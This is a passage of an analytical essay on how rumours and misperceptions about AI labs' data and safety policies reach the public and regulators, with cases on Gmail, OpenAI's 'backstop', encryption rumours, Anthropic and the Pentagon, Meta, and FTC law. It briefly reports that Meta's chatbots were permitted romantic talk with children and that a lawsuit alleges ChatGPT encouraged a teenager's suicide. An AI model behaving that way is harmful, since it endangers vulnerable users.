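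A rumour can add less support for regulation when most people already favour it. Suppose three-quarters of the public favour regulation, and a rumour reaches one person in five and persuades one in 20 of the unconvinced people it reaches. Support then rises by 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points. If only 30% had been in favour, the same rumour would have added 0.7 points.

Support for particular policies has more room to rise. Average support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey, for example, was 4.8 out of 7. A rumour could also make people care more about a rule they already favour, which a question about agreement would not measure. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where public views on regulation have shifted sharply after prominent events. But nuclear accidents are real and can kill people, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a false claim about a settings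 page.

### Misperceptions that favour the labs

Many false beliefs make a lab look more careful than it is. These beliefs seldom go viral because they don't alarm anyone, and the lab has little reason to deny them.

The belief that chats are confidential affects users most. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average they doubted that their own conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. But in the workplace survey described earlier, 90% thought that ChatGPT would anonymise their personal information. People can doubt that a company will keep their conversations private and still assume that it removes their names.

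King and colleagues found weaker support for that assumption in the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They reviewed the policies as of May 2025, plus one later change at Anthropic. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from users' chats before training on them. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Google and OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers might read some conversations, and Google asked users not to enter anything confidential. The companies typically excluded business customers from training, so an employee's assumption could be correct for a work account but not a personal one.

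Another comforting but mistaken belief is that deleting a chat or opting out of training removes the data everywhere. Opting out did shorten how long Anthropic kept chats, from five years to 30 days. But according to King and colleagues, every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google kept conversations for three years if its reviewers had seen them, and stored them separately from the user's account. A company may also keep using a model trained on a chat that the user later deleted.

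Some mistakes about opting out make the company look worse, because users think they have less control than they do. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that most did not know they could stop ChatGPT training on their conversations. The researchers partly blamed the design of the opt-out, which they said discouraged people from using it.

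Beliefs about the law are harder to judge because the law has changed. In 2025, the belief that a lab's safety framework was legally binding was mostly wrong. Under California's SB 53, it is now right about large developers, though not every pledge has become a legal obligation. The belief that the law already requires safety testing is partly right in California. A developer must carry out the tests its framework promises, but it writes the framework itself. People who believe a government agency approves each model before release, as one does for medicines, are imagining a much stricter system.

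These beliefs could lower regulatory pressure in a way that ordinary polls miss. People who strongly agree that AI requires regulation may assume that the government already regulates it and see no reason to support a new bill, but a pollster would count them as likely supporters. Similarly, users who think their chats are anonymous see no reason to complain to a privacy regulator. If trust in the industry reduces support for rules, beliefs that flatter the labs would lower support further. But the evidence for that effect is correlational, so it can't show that trust lowers support, just as similar correlations can't show that rumours raise it.

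Correcting these beliefs might not produce a demand for rules either, because some users who know the risks are resigned to them. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Some expected privacy protections that the law did not give them. Others knew the risks but kept using chatbots because therapy cost too much or they had nobody else to talk to. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were similarly resigned, and two said that "You can't have it both ways".

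People's reactions may depend on which safeguard they learn is missing. Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and varied the details at random. People found sharing more acceptable when they had given informed consent or when the company had anonymised the data or removed personal details. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. This suggests that people would be more bothered to learn that a lab doesn't strip names from chats than to learn which companies receive the data. The finding on consent would also explain why the Gmail rumour, which claimed that Google had signed everyone up without asking, bothered people.

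A lab's reputation may also suffer when someone exposes an error that made it look good. In *Beliefs Don’t Always Persevere*, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) gave 253 students biographies of two fictional state senators, Michael and Harold Davis. Some students also read that Michael had sponsored a bill to give free university tuition and board to qualifying school leavers. Some of these students then read a correction in which the newspaper apologised for confusing him with Harold.

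| What students read | Warmth towards Michael (out of 10) | Warmth towards Harold (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| False report that Michael sponsored the bill | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| False report and correction | 5.8 | 7.0 |

People ended up with a lower opinion of Michael than they started with, even though the mistake was the newspaper's. Cobb and colleagues found this drop in all three of their experiments. They think people try to remove the influence of the false report but overestimate how much it had helped him. When the information is negative, people seem to remove too little of its influence.

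Part of the drop in this study may simply come from comparing Harold and Michael. Harold's rating fell by 0.6 when the students merely read that Michael had sponsored the bill, presumably because Harold looked worse by comparison. After the correction, Michael looked worse instead. A correction about a lab would not create this contrast unless it praised a rival, as a comparison of privacy policies well might.

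If the punishment effect applies to labs, people who thought ChatGPT made their data anonymous could, after learning otherwise, trust OpenAI less than people who had never thought about it. OpenAI would then do better to correct the belief before a journalist does, though it would still lose some unearned goodwill.

### An experiment on rumours and regulation

Researchers could measure these effects directly by randomly assigning people to four groups in an experiment on the Gmail rumour. One group would read the viral warning, and a second would read the warning followed by a correction. A third would read only an accurate account: Google reworded and moved its settings, its smart features process email, and it denies training Gemini on Gmail. The control group would read an unrelated story about Google, so that all four groups would be thinking about the company.

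Everyone would first answer questions about their trust in Google, other labs and the government. Afterwards, they would say whether they believed the claim, answer the trust questions again, and rate both general rules and specific ones, such as requiring consent before a company trains AI on private messages. The researchers would repeat the questions about a month later without reminding anyone of the article, because corrections can lose much of their effect within two weeks.

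| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Rumour with control | The whole effect of the false claim |
| Rumour and correction with control | What the claim leaves behind after people learn that it is wrong |
| Accurate account with control | What the truth does to trust and policy views |
| Rumour with accurate account | How much of the damage depends on the falsehood |

The last comparison matters most for deciding whether misinformation is distorting public opinion. If the accurate account lowers trust in Google as much as the rumour does, the rumour has led people to roughly the opinion they would have formed from the facts. If the rumour lowers trust far more, the falsehood caused the difference.

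The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each needs about 16/*d*² people. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, but a difference of 0.05, the size suggested by the AIMS figures, requires 6,400, or about 25,600 across four groups. Asking about trust and policy views beforehand lets researchers compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which roughly halves the required number if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7. People also drop out between surveys. Nyhan and colleagues analysed 825 people on the night of the debate and 527 five days later.

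Repeating the experiment with a claim that flatters the lab, such as that ChatGPT makes users' data anonymous, would test whether such beliefs reduce support for regulation and whether correcting them lowers trust below its starting level. It would also show whether people respond by demanding regulation or by becoming resigned.

The rumour-only group presents an ethical problem, because measuring how long the damage lasts would mean letting people believe a false claim about a real company for a month. Correcting them at the end of the first session would be fairer but would make the later comparison impossible. An invented lab would avoid harm to any company, but people would not have years of experience with it, as they do with Google, and that experience may be much of the reason they believed the rumour. A reasonable compromise would be to measure immediate effects with a real company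 and lasting effects with an invented lab, and to treat the invented-lab results as a rough guide to how long the effects would last for a real company.

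## How public concern reaches regulators

Officials may not respond even to large shifts in public opinion, and they can act on matters most people have never heard of. The effect of a false claim about a lab therefore depends on who in government hears it, what they are already working on and what they know privately. The main theories of how public concern leads to official action come from studies of toxic waste, health care, transport and nuclear power, but they offer ways to check whether a particular claim influenced a particular official.

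### How alarm feeds on itself

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that this shortcut can mislead a whole society when people also take their cues from one another. When someone makes a claim in public, others can recall it more easily and so find it more plausible. Some of them repeat it to a larger audience, and the process starts again. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and identify two motives that drive it.

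One reason people adopt others' concerns is that those who know little about a risk reasonably assume that people who seem worried know something. Economists model this as people speaking in turn. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has a private hint that points the right way two times in three. The first two speakers follow their hints. If both call the claim true, their hints together make it four times as likely to be true as false. A third person whose hint points the other way should still put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour, so she agrees with them, and so does everyone after her. The agreement of the third and later speakers adds no evidence, because they would have said the same thing whatever their hints were.

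If the claim is false, the first two speakers will both be wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. When they disagree, the next pair starts over. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

The other motive is reputation. People who doubt a popular claim may keep quiet, or even endorse it, because they expect disapproval for speaking up. Their silence misleads people who rely on what others say, since the claim appears to have no informed critics.

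Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such cascades to advance an agenda, which may be selfish, altruistic or both. They can work anywhere, including government, the media and business.

Evidence that a risk is small may do little to stop a cascade. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people offered about the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, even when the risk varied tenfold. In another, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure neglect probabilities in the same way.

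### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. From 1942 to 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the school board for $1. The town put a school and a playground on it and more than 200 houses nearby. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Early in 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but said these levels posed no threat.

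That June, Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming stories in the local newspaper and went door to door organising protests. In August the state's health commissioner spoke of a "great and imminent peril" and advised moving pregnant women and children under two. This alarmed the other residents. Governor Hugh Carey, who was fighting a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency.

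Within days, scientists were signalling that officials had overstated the danger. Fear grew anyway, and people who questioned the health studies risked being called accessories to a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the New York Times put it on the front page. Researchers later discredited the study, but by then Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress had passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years. In 1982 the EPA reported finding no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples.

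The Love Canal case supports part of the theory better than the rest. The EPA was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before the publicity began, so the public alarm did not give officials the idea. Kuran and Sunstein claim that the publicity was crucial to getting the law passed, which is plausible but harder to prove.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

Officials can work on only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call these problems the agenda. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy over four years. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or a dramatic event. Specialists work on proposals, often for years, and political conditions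 change with elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so they tend to benefit people who already have a proposal ready.

Love Canal fits Kingdon's account well, since the EPA had a draft, the press publicised the problem, and Carey and Carter both faced elections. The account also implies that a rumour about a lab is more likely to affect when officials act than what they do, because they will usually use a proposal that somebody wrote earlier for other reasons.

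Kingdon also found that the press had less influence on the agenda than he had expected. Journalists mostly reported on what officials were already doing, although heavy coverage could speed it up. So when official action follows a rise in headlines, the reporters may have been covering work that officials had already begun.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policies often stay much the same for decades and then change abruptly. They argued that a small group of officials and interested companies can control a policy as long as the public has a favourable image of it. When critics change that image, other institutions take an interest, and opponents who lost in one institution can try again in another. Their best-known example is American nuclear power. A friendly federal agency and congressional committee oversaw the industry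 while most people associated it with progress. As news coverage turned towards accidents and waste, opponents took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees.

AI labs face many such institutions, including state attorneys general, data protection authorities, courts, legislatures and security agencies. A false claim can have some official effect by convincing just one of them. But these theories mainly concern attention, which accurate claims can attract as well as false ones, so the theories alone can't show that officials acted on a mistake.

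### Well-founded alarm and private knowledge

Calling a wave of public concern an "availability cascade" describes how it spread and leaves open whether it was justified. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples and say that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems. The waste under the Love Canal school was real, whatever its effect on health.

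Another objection is that officials often know things the public doesn't. A company may brief an agency in private weeks before a rumour about the same matter appears online. If the agency then acts, outsiders naturally connect its action to the rumour, although officials may have been responding to the briefing. The rumour may even have come from someone who knew about the briefing.

Officials may also quote a viral post to justify something they already planned to do, so its claim can appear in the official record without having changed anyone's mind.

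### Three tests

Three tests can help to separate these possibilities.

- **Timing.** The claim has to come before the action. A rumour that appears after officials have started work can't have started it, though it may have hurried them along. If the claim did come first, it could still be a coincidence.
- **Citation.** A letter, order or bill analysis that mentions the claim shows that it reached the officials, and that they thought it useful. It doesn't show that they would have done nothing without it.
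- **Persistence.** If officials drop the matter once the claim turns out to be false, they were probably relying on it. If they continue, they may have had other reasons from the start.

The persistence of a regulatory action is the hardest to interpret, because official programmes acquire budgets, staff and supporters. Congress kept funding Superfund long after the EPA's reassuring study, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. A policy that began with a false claim could therefore outlast the correction, so an action that fades is more informative than one that continues.

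### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its computing projects. She said a federal "backstop", or guarantee, would make lenders more willing to lend. Many people concluded that OpenAI wanted taxpayers to cover its debts. That evening, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the company was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

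The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed. He added that he didn't think anyone had really asked for one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

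OpenAI had asked the government for help in a letter to the White House's science and technology office on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke. It proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server makers and electricity grid parts, and recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. This is consistent with Altman's statement, but anyone who took his denial to mean that OpenAI wanted no public money would have been mistaken. The letter did not ask the government to guarantee OpenAI's own data-centre debts, though the claim that OpenAI had asked for this was a fair reading of what Friar had said on stage.

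The timing is clear here because Sacks was plainly replying to the uproar. But he only promised not to do something that, in his view, nobody had requested, and the promise required nothing of the government.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pressed both the administration and OpenAI over a possible bailout, and she continued after Friar and Altman had clarified the company's position. She wasn't necessarily relying on a false belief. Altman's post denying that OpenAI wanted guarantees also put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and a senator could reasonably ask who would pay if the company's revenue fell short. Friar's remark probably gave Warren an opportunity to raise that question.

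### Rumours about broken encryption

The clearest test of whether rumours move security agencies came a year later. On the last weekend of November 2026, people on social media began to claim that an AI lab, usually named as Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet's traffic. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer set off speculation by sharing a link to an unpublished statement by 21 cryptography experts. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a post warning that the results would be "apocalyptic" if the rumours were true. Elon Musk, whose lab xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that he had "heard this from a few people" (*German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*,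 The Straits Times, 2026).

Anthropic published results on the evening of Monday 30 November describing how a future quantum computer might attack the mathematics behind two newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. No existing machine can carry out the attack, and it does not apply to RSA.

Many people took this as the end of the story. In *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt*, published the next morning, the writer Paul Walsh complained that security staff had wasted time on a scare about nothing. He was right that Anthropic hadn't broken RSA, but wrong to assume that nothing else lay behind the rumours. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), they added that the weaknesses were unrelated to the November papers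 and posed no immediate threat to the public. The rumour had therefore exaggerated something real that almost nobody outside the labs and the government knew about.

By then, several outlets had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked labs to pause research of this kind. The reports indicate that the rumours did not prompt the request, so it does not appear to be a case of false claims shaping policy.

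Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the New York Times account and places the NSA's request weeks earlier, before the rumours began. He also cites a report in The Information that in mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, ordered staff not to apply its models to mathematics that might undermine encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which one unnamed source says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the private talks back to the summer, when the labs began telling the government that they were progressing much faster than expected.

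| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs and the government begin private talks | VandeHei |
| October | Anthropic's work goes on hold | Geo News, from one unnamed source |
| Mid-November | OpenAI tells researchers to stop certain work | Faisal, citing The Information |
| November | Google's work comes to a standstill | Geo News, from unnamed sources |
| 28–29 November | Rumours about RSA spread widely | Pearl; Tangermann |
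| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its quantum papers | Faisal |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption | Caputo and colleagues |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm weaknesses | Anthropic |

The accounts differ on details but agree that there was an order. They all appeared after the rumours and rest on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The labs could settle the matter, but they said in their joint statement that they were not publishing "exact discovery timelines", and the statement doesn't mention a pause. Altman came closer to confirming the order when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds. VandeHei writes that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

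According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*, the agency disputed reports on 8 December that it had requested a pause. The NSA could say it isn't slowing AI and still have made a request about one narrow kind of research. Whether or not it made a formal request, the timing makes it very unlikely that the November rumours caused the labs' pauses. The pauses may instead have caused the rumours, since researchers whose employers suddenly stop their work are likely to talk about it.

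*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the NSA's announcement of 2 December, in which the agency attributes the new urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, alongside existing worries about quantum computers. It doesn't mention online speculation. The NSA's interest also outlasted the RSA rumour. A week after Anthropic's papers had undercut the rumour, Reuters reported that the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, and a first look at significant findings.

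The rumours led one agency to act. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said it had opened a review after Musk's statement, according to EconoTimes' *Germany’s BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence, because officials seldom name the post that prompted them. The review was also modest and sensible. The agency's cryptographers were checking a claim that would have been very serious if true, and they did not confirm it.

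But the review was then taken as evidence for the rumour. Tangermann wrote in a headline that the German agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", when it had said only that its experts were reviewing the claim. A reader might reasonably have thought that a government had found something. This was an informational cascade, in which the agency was reacting to Musk, who was repeating what he had heard, and readers counted both as independent support.

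The speculation also affected what officials said in public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages, during which Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. An unnamed American official assured the public that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food. Even the NSA's warning had come with official reassurance that there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

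This case doesn't fit well with any theory in which public demand leads to regulation, because the most consequential action happened in private, before the public was alarmed. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or held back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. When officials and labs keep such rules secret, the public can't form accurate beliefs about them, and rumours are likely.

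### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, officials described the company's policy very differently from how Anthropic did, even though they had access to it and had negotiated over it for months.

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic declined. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

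Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Pentagon officials said they did not want to conduct mass surveillance, which they said was already illegal, or use weapons without human involvement. They also said a private company should not decide what the armed forces could do within the law. Anthropic described its limits as two narrow exceptions that had never stopped a mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves.

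The Pentagon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of one conversation. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei said the military could call the company to work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence.

The dispute was over who would decide whether an unclear case fell under one of the two uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, not over what those uses were. The word "veto" was loaded but understandable if Anthropic would decide, and wrong if the Pentagon would decide and Anthropic could only object afterwards. The veto claim is therefore contested rather than a plain misperception.

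The allegation that Anthropic could manipulate Claude during an operation is more specific and easier to test. The company denied in a sworn statement that it could do this. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, told the court that no one at Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, that the Pentagon had never raised the manipulation worry during the negotiations, and that Anthropic first saw it in the government's court papers. If she is right, the allegation came after the decision it was meant to justify and would clearly fail the timing test. Heck works for one of the parties, but she made her statement under penalty of perjury.

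Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These early rulings addressed whether the government could act as it did and did not decide which side had described Anthropic's policy correctly.

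Officials who dealt with Anthropic directly and had access to its terms made the disputed claims themselves. Public rumour was not needed, and correcting the public would have had little effect on the outcome. By December the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was dealing with Anthropic over encryption.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

For comparison, Reuters accurately reported on 14 August 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document was more than 200 pages long and set out what the chatbots could say. Reuters reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the examples were mistakes that conflicted with its policies and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

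The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited the report as he opened an investigation and demanded documents from Meta. By the end of August, 44 state and territorial attorneys general had written to leading AI companies about child safety, using Meta's guidelines as an example. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In October Hawley and a Democratic colleague introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots.

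The report passes all three tests for at least the early steps. It came before them, officials cited it, and they continued after Meta had removed the passages. The last point needs careful interpretation because Meta had corrected its policy, but nobody had shown that the report was wrong. The removal also prompted officials to ask who had approved the passages.

The later steps may have had other causes. In late August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Several states were already considering bills on companion chatbots, and California's legislature had been working on one since January. As Kingdon would expect, the report arrived when proposals and a receptive political climate already existed.

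Officials responded much more strongly than they did to the "backstop" remark or to the RSA rumour in Germany. The report's accuracy probably helped, since investigators can demand a document that exists, and a company that has confirmed it can't easily dispute the facts. But the subject may have mattered just as much. Protecting children has support in both parties and few opponents, so a false report on the same subject might also have produced letters within days. These cases can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the subject.

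### Who gains from a claim

Politicians can gain from responding to alarm and lose from dismissing it. When Governor Carey was running for re-election, Love Canal residents shouted at him that he was a murderer. Two years later, he used President Carter's need for his support in the Democratic primary to get $15 million in federal money towards the relocated residents' new homes. Denying a request that hardly anyone supports can also help politicians, and costs even less, as Sacks's promise on bailouts shows.

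Campaigners need attention to succeed. Gibbs and her neighbours took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she called "a way of keeping us in the news". Campaigners for AI rules have similar reasons to repeat vivid claims about a lab, and little time to check them. But getting a claim wrong is risky, because the lab can use the mistake to discredit their other claims.

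Rivals can benefit without saying anything. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but that isn't evidence that it spread any of the claims about Anthropic's policy. Rumours from people with a motive to harm a lab also don't always harm it. Musk's post about RSA, for example, made a competitor look extraordinarily capable.

The RSA rumour was good for Anthropic's investors. The company's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday and held their value after the papers turned out to be much less alarming, according to Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*. Labs have mixed incentives when a rumour exaggerates their power. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that their businesses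 were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A company can profit from a rumour it didn't plan, though Walsh took this kind of benefit as a sign of intent and called the labs' vague hints "nefarious". Neither lab wanted the threat of restrictions that followed. The technology industry and independent experts opposed the NSA's proposed controls, according to Geller (2026), *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

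Those who want less regulation gain from describing concern as hysteria. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested heavily in AI, calls availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he introduces the idea with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein's paper is less one-sided. Its examples of availability entrepreneurs include companies that publicise unusually large damages awards to win support for limiting lawsuits. An investor who publicises the silliest fears about AI to discredit the rest uses the same method.

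Labs gain most directly from calling criticism a misunderstanding. Sometimes they are right, as when people thought OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from discussing the law. But Friar blamed her choice of word for a reaction to what she had actually said, and Meta said that rules its staff had approved were errors. False rumours make this reply more believable, because officials who have investigated a few become slower to act on the next complaint. A regulator can guard against this by asking the lab for the document in question, as Hawley did with Meta, before accepting either the accusation or the company's account.

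## Laws on what labs say about their policies

Senator Hawley could demand Meta's chatbot guidelines because Reuters had already shown that they existed. Deception and disclosure laws can work without a leak. Deception law punishes a company whose own words mislead its customers, and regulators who apply it expect people to skim. Disclosure laws make labs publish documents before anyone asks for them, but these laws help only if somebody reads the documents closely.

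### When a false belief is the company's fault

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained what it must establish to find a practice deceptive.

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who actually fell for it.
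2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. The point was "material", meaning likely to affect what people chose or did.

A company isn't liable for every odd interpretation. The letter borrows an example from a 1963 ruling, which said a baker elsewhere can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC also judges the overall impression. Many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down or in small print may not correct a misleading one. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

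The test applies to the company's own conduct, so a stranger's post can't count against the company. Whoever forged the Claude ban notice misled people about Anthropic, but Anthropic didn't mislead anyone. Companies also have no general duty to correct rumours. The FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers.

The law is less clear about beliefs that people form by themselves. The letter covers failing to disclose information that would keep a "reasonable expectation or belief" from being misleading. Many workers expect ChatGPT to anonymise what they type. If OpenAI's advertising or design encouraged that belief, the company could be liable for not correcting it. If workers assumed it on their own, the FTC would have a weaker case and might need a survey showing what people expected and why.

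A company's reply to a rumour can also count as a claim about its product. When Google denied training Gemini on Gmail, it made an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A false denial could therefore expose Google to an FTC case that it would not have faced if it had said nothing.

Companies sometimes create alarming beliefs about themselves. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes FTC cases against a large media company and two marketing firms that sold a service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly claimed that it chose adverts using conversations picked up by people's smart devices, and that those people had agreed. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to conversations, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The proposed settlements total $930,000. Anyone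 who cited the marketing as proof that phones eavesdrop was relying on the firms' false claims.

### A settings page under the test

Suppose an email company groups several switches under the heading "smart features", much as Google did in Gmail, and leaves them on. One switch controls spam sorting, and another lets a chatbot read messages to answer questions about them. The small print explains both accurately. The company doesn't train its AI on anyone's mail.

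| What a user believes | Source of the belief | Likely result under the 1983 test |
|---|---|---|
| The switches only sort mail | The heading | A fairly strong case against the company |
| The company trains its AI on private mail | The wording beside a switch | Arguable, but unlikely to interest the FTC |
| The company trains its AI on private mail | A blogger's post | No case against the company |

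A company faces the greatest legal risk when people mistakenly believe its policy is better than it is. The company wrote the heading that gives this impression, a reasonable person might not read past it, and some users would switch the chatbot off if they understood what it did. Accurate small print may not protect the company.

The unflattering belief could also satisfy the test if the wording reasonably supports it. A security firm read Gmail's menu that way, so the mistake isn't limited to a few foolish readers. The belief can affect what people do, because some will turn off features they would have liked to keep. But they lose only some convenience, and the mistake has hurt the company more than its customers.

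The FTC would need an experiment to separate the page's effect from the blogger's. It could show the new page to one random group and a neutral page to another, then ask both what the company does with their mail. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second said the company trains AI on their mail, the wording would account for 15 percentage points. The other 25 points would reflect rumours, general suspicion and guessing. A company could run the same test before it publishes the page, for much less than the cost of a lawsuit.

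### Changing terms quietly

The FTC's *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024) also warns companies about changing their terms without telling people clearly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Quietly Changing Privacy Policies May Be an Unfair or Deceptive Practice* (2024) quotes its central point, that a company may break the law if it adopts looser data practices, such as using customers' data for AI training, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) recalls a similar case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had changed its privacy policy without notice in order to share customers' data.

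The warning concerns silent edits that let a company apply looser practices to data people have already handed over, so it doesn't make every silent edit illegal. OpenAI's October 2025 rewording of its rule on professional advice was different because it concerned what customers may do.

The FTC's leadership has since changed. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency had removed at least three AI posts that staff wrote under its previous chair. A blog post from that period is therefore weak evidence of the FTC's current policy, and its actions are better evidence. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its investigations and orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. DiResta explains that the FTC cancelled an order that December against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, because the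 complaint didn't show that Rytr itself had deceived anyone.

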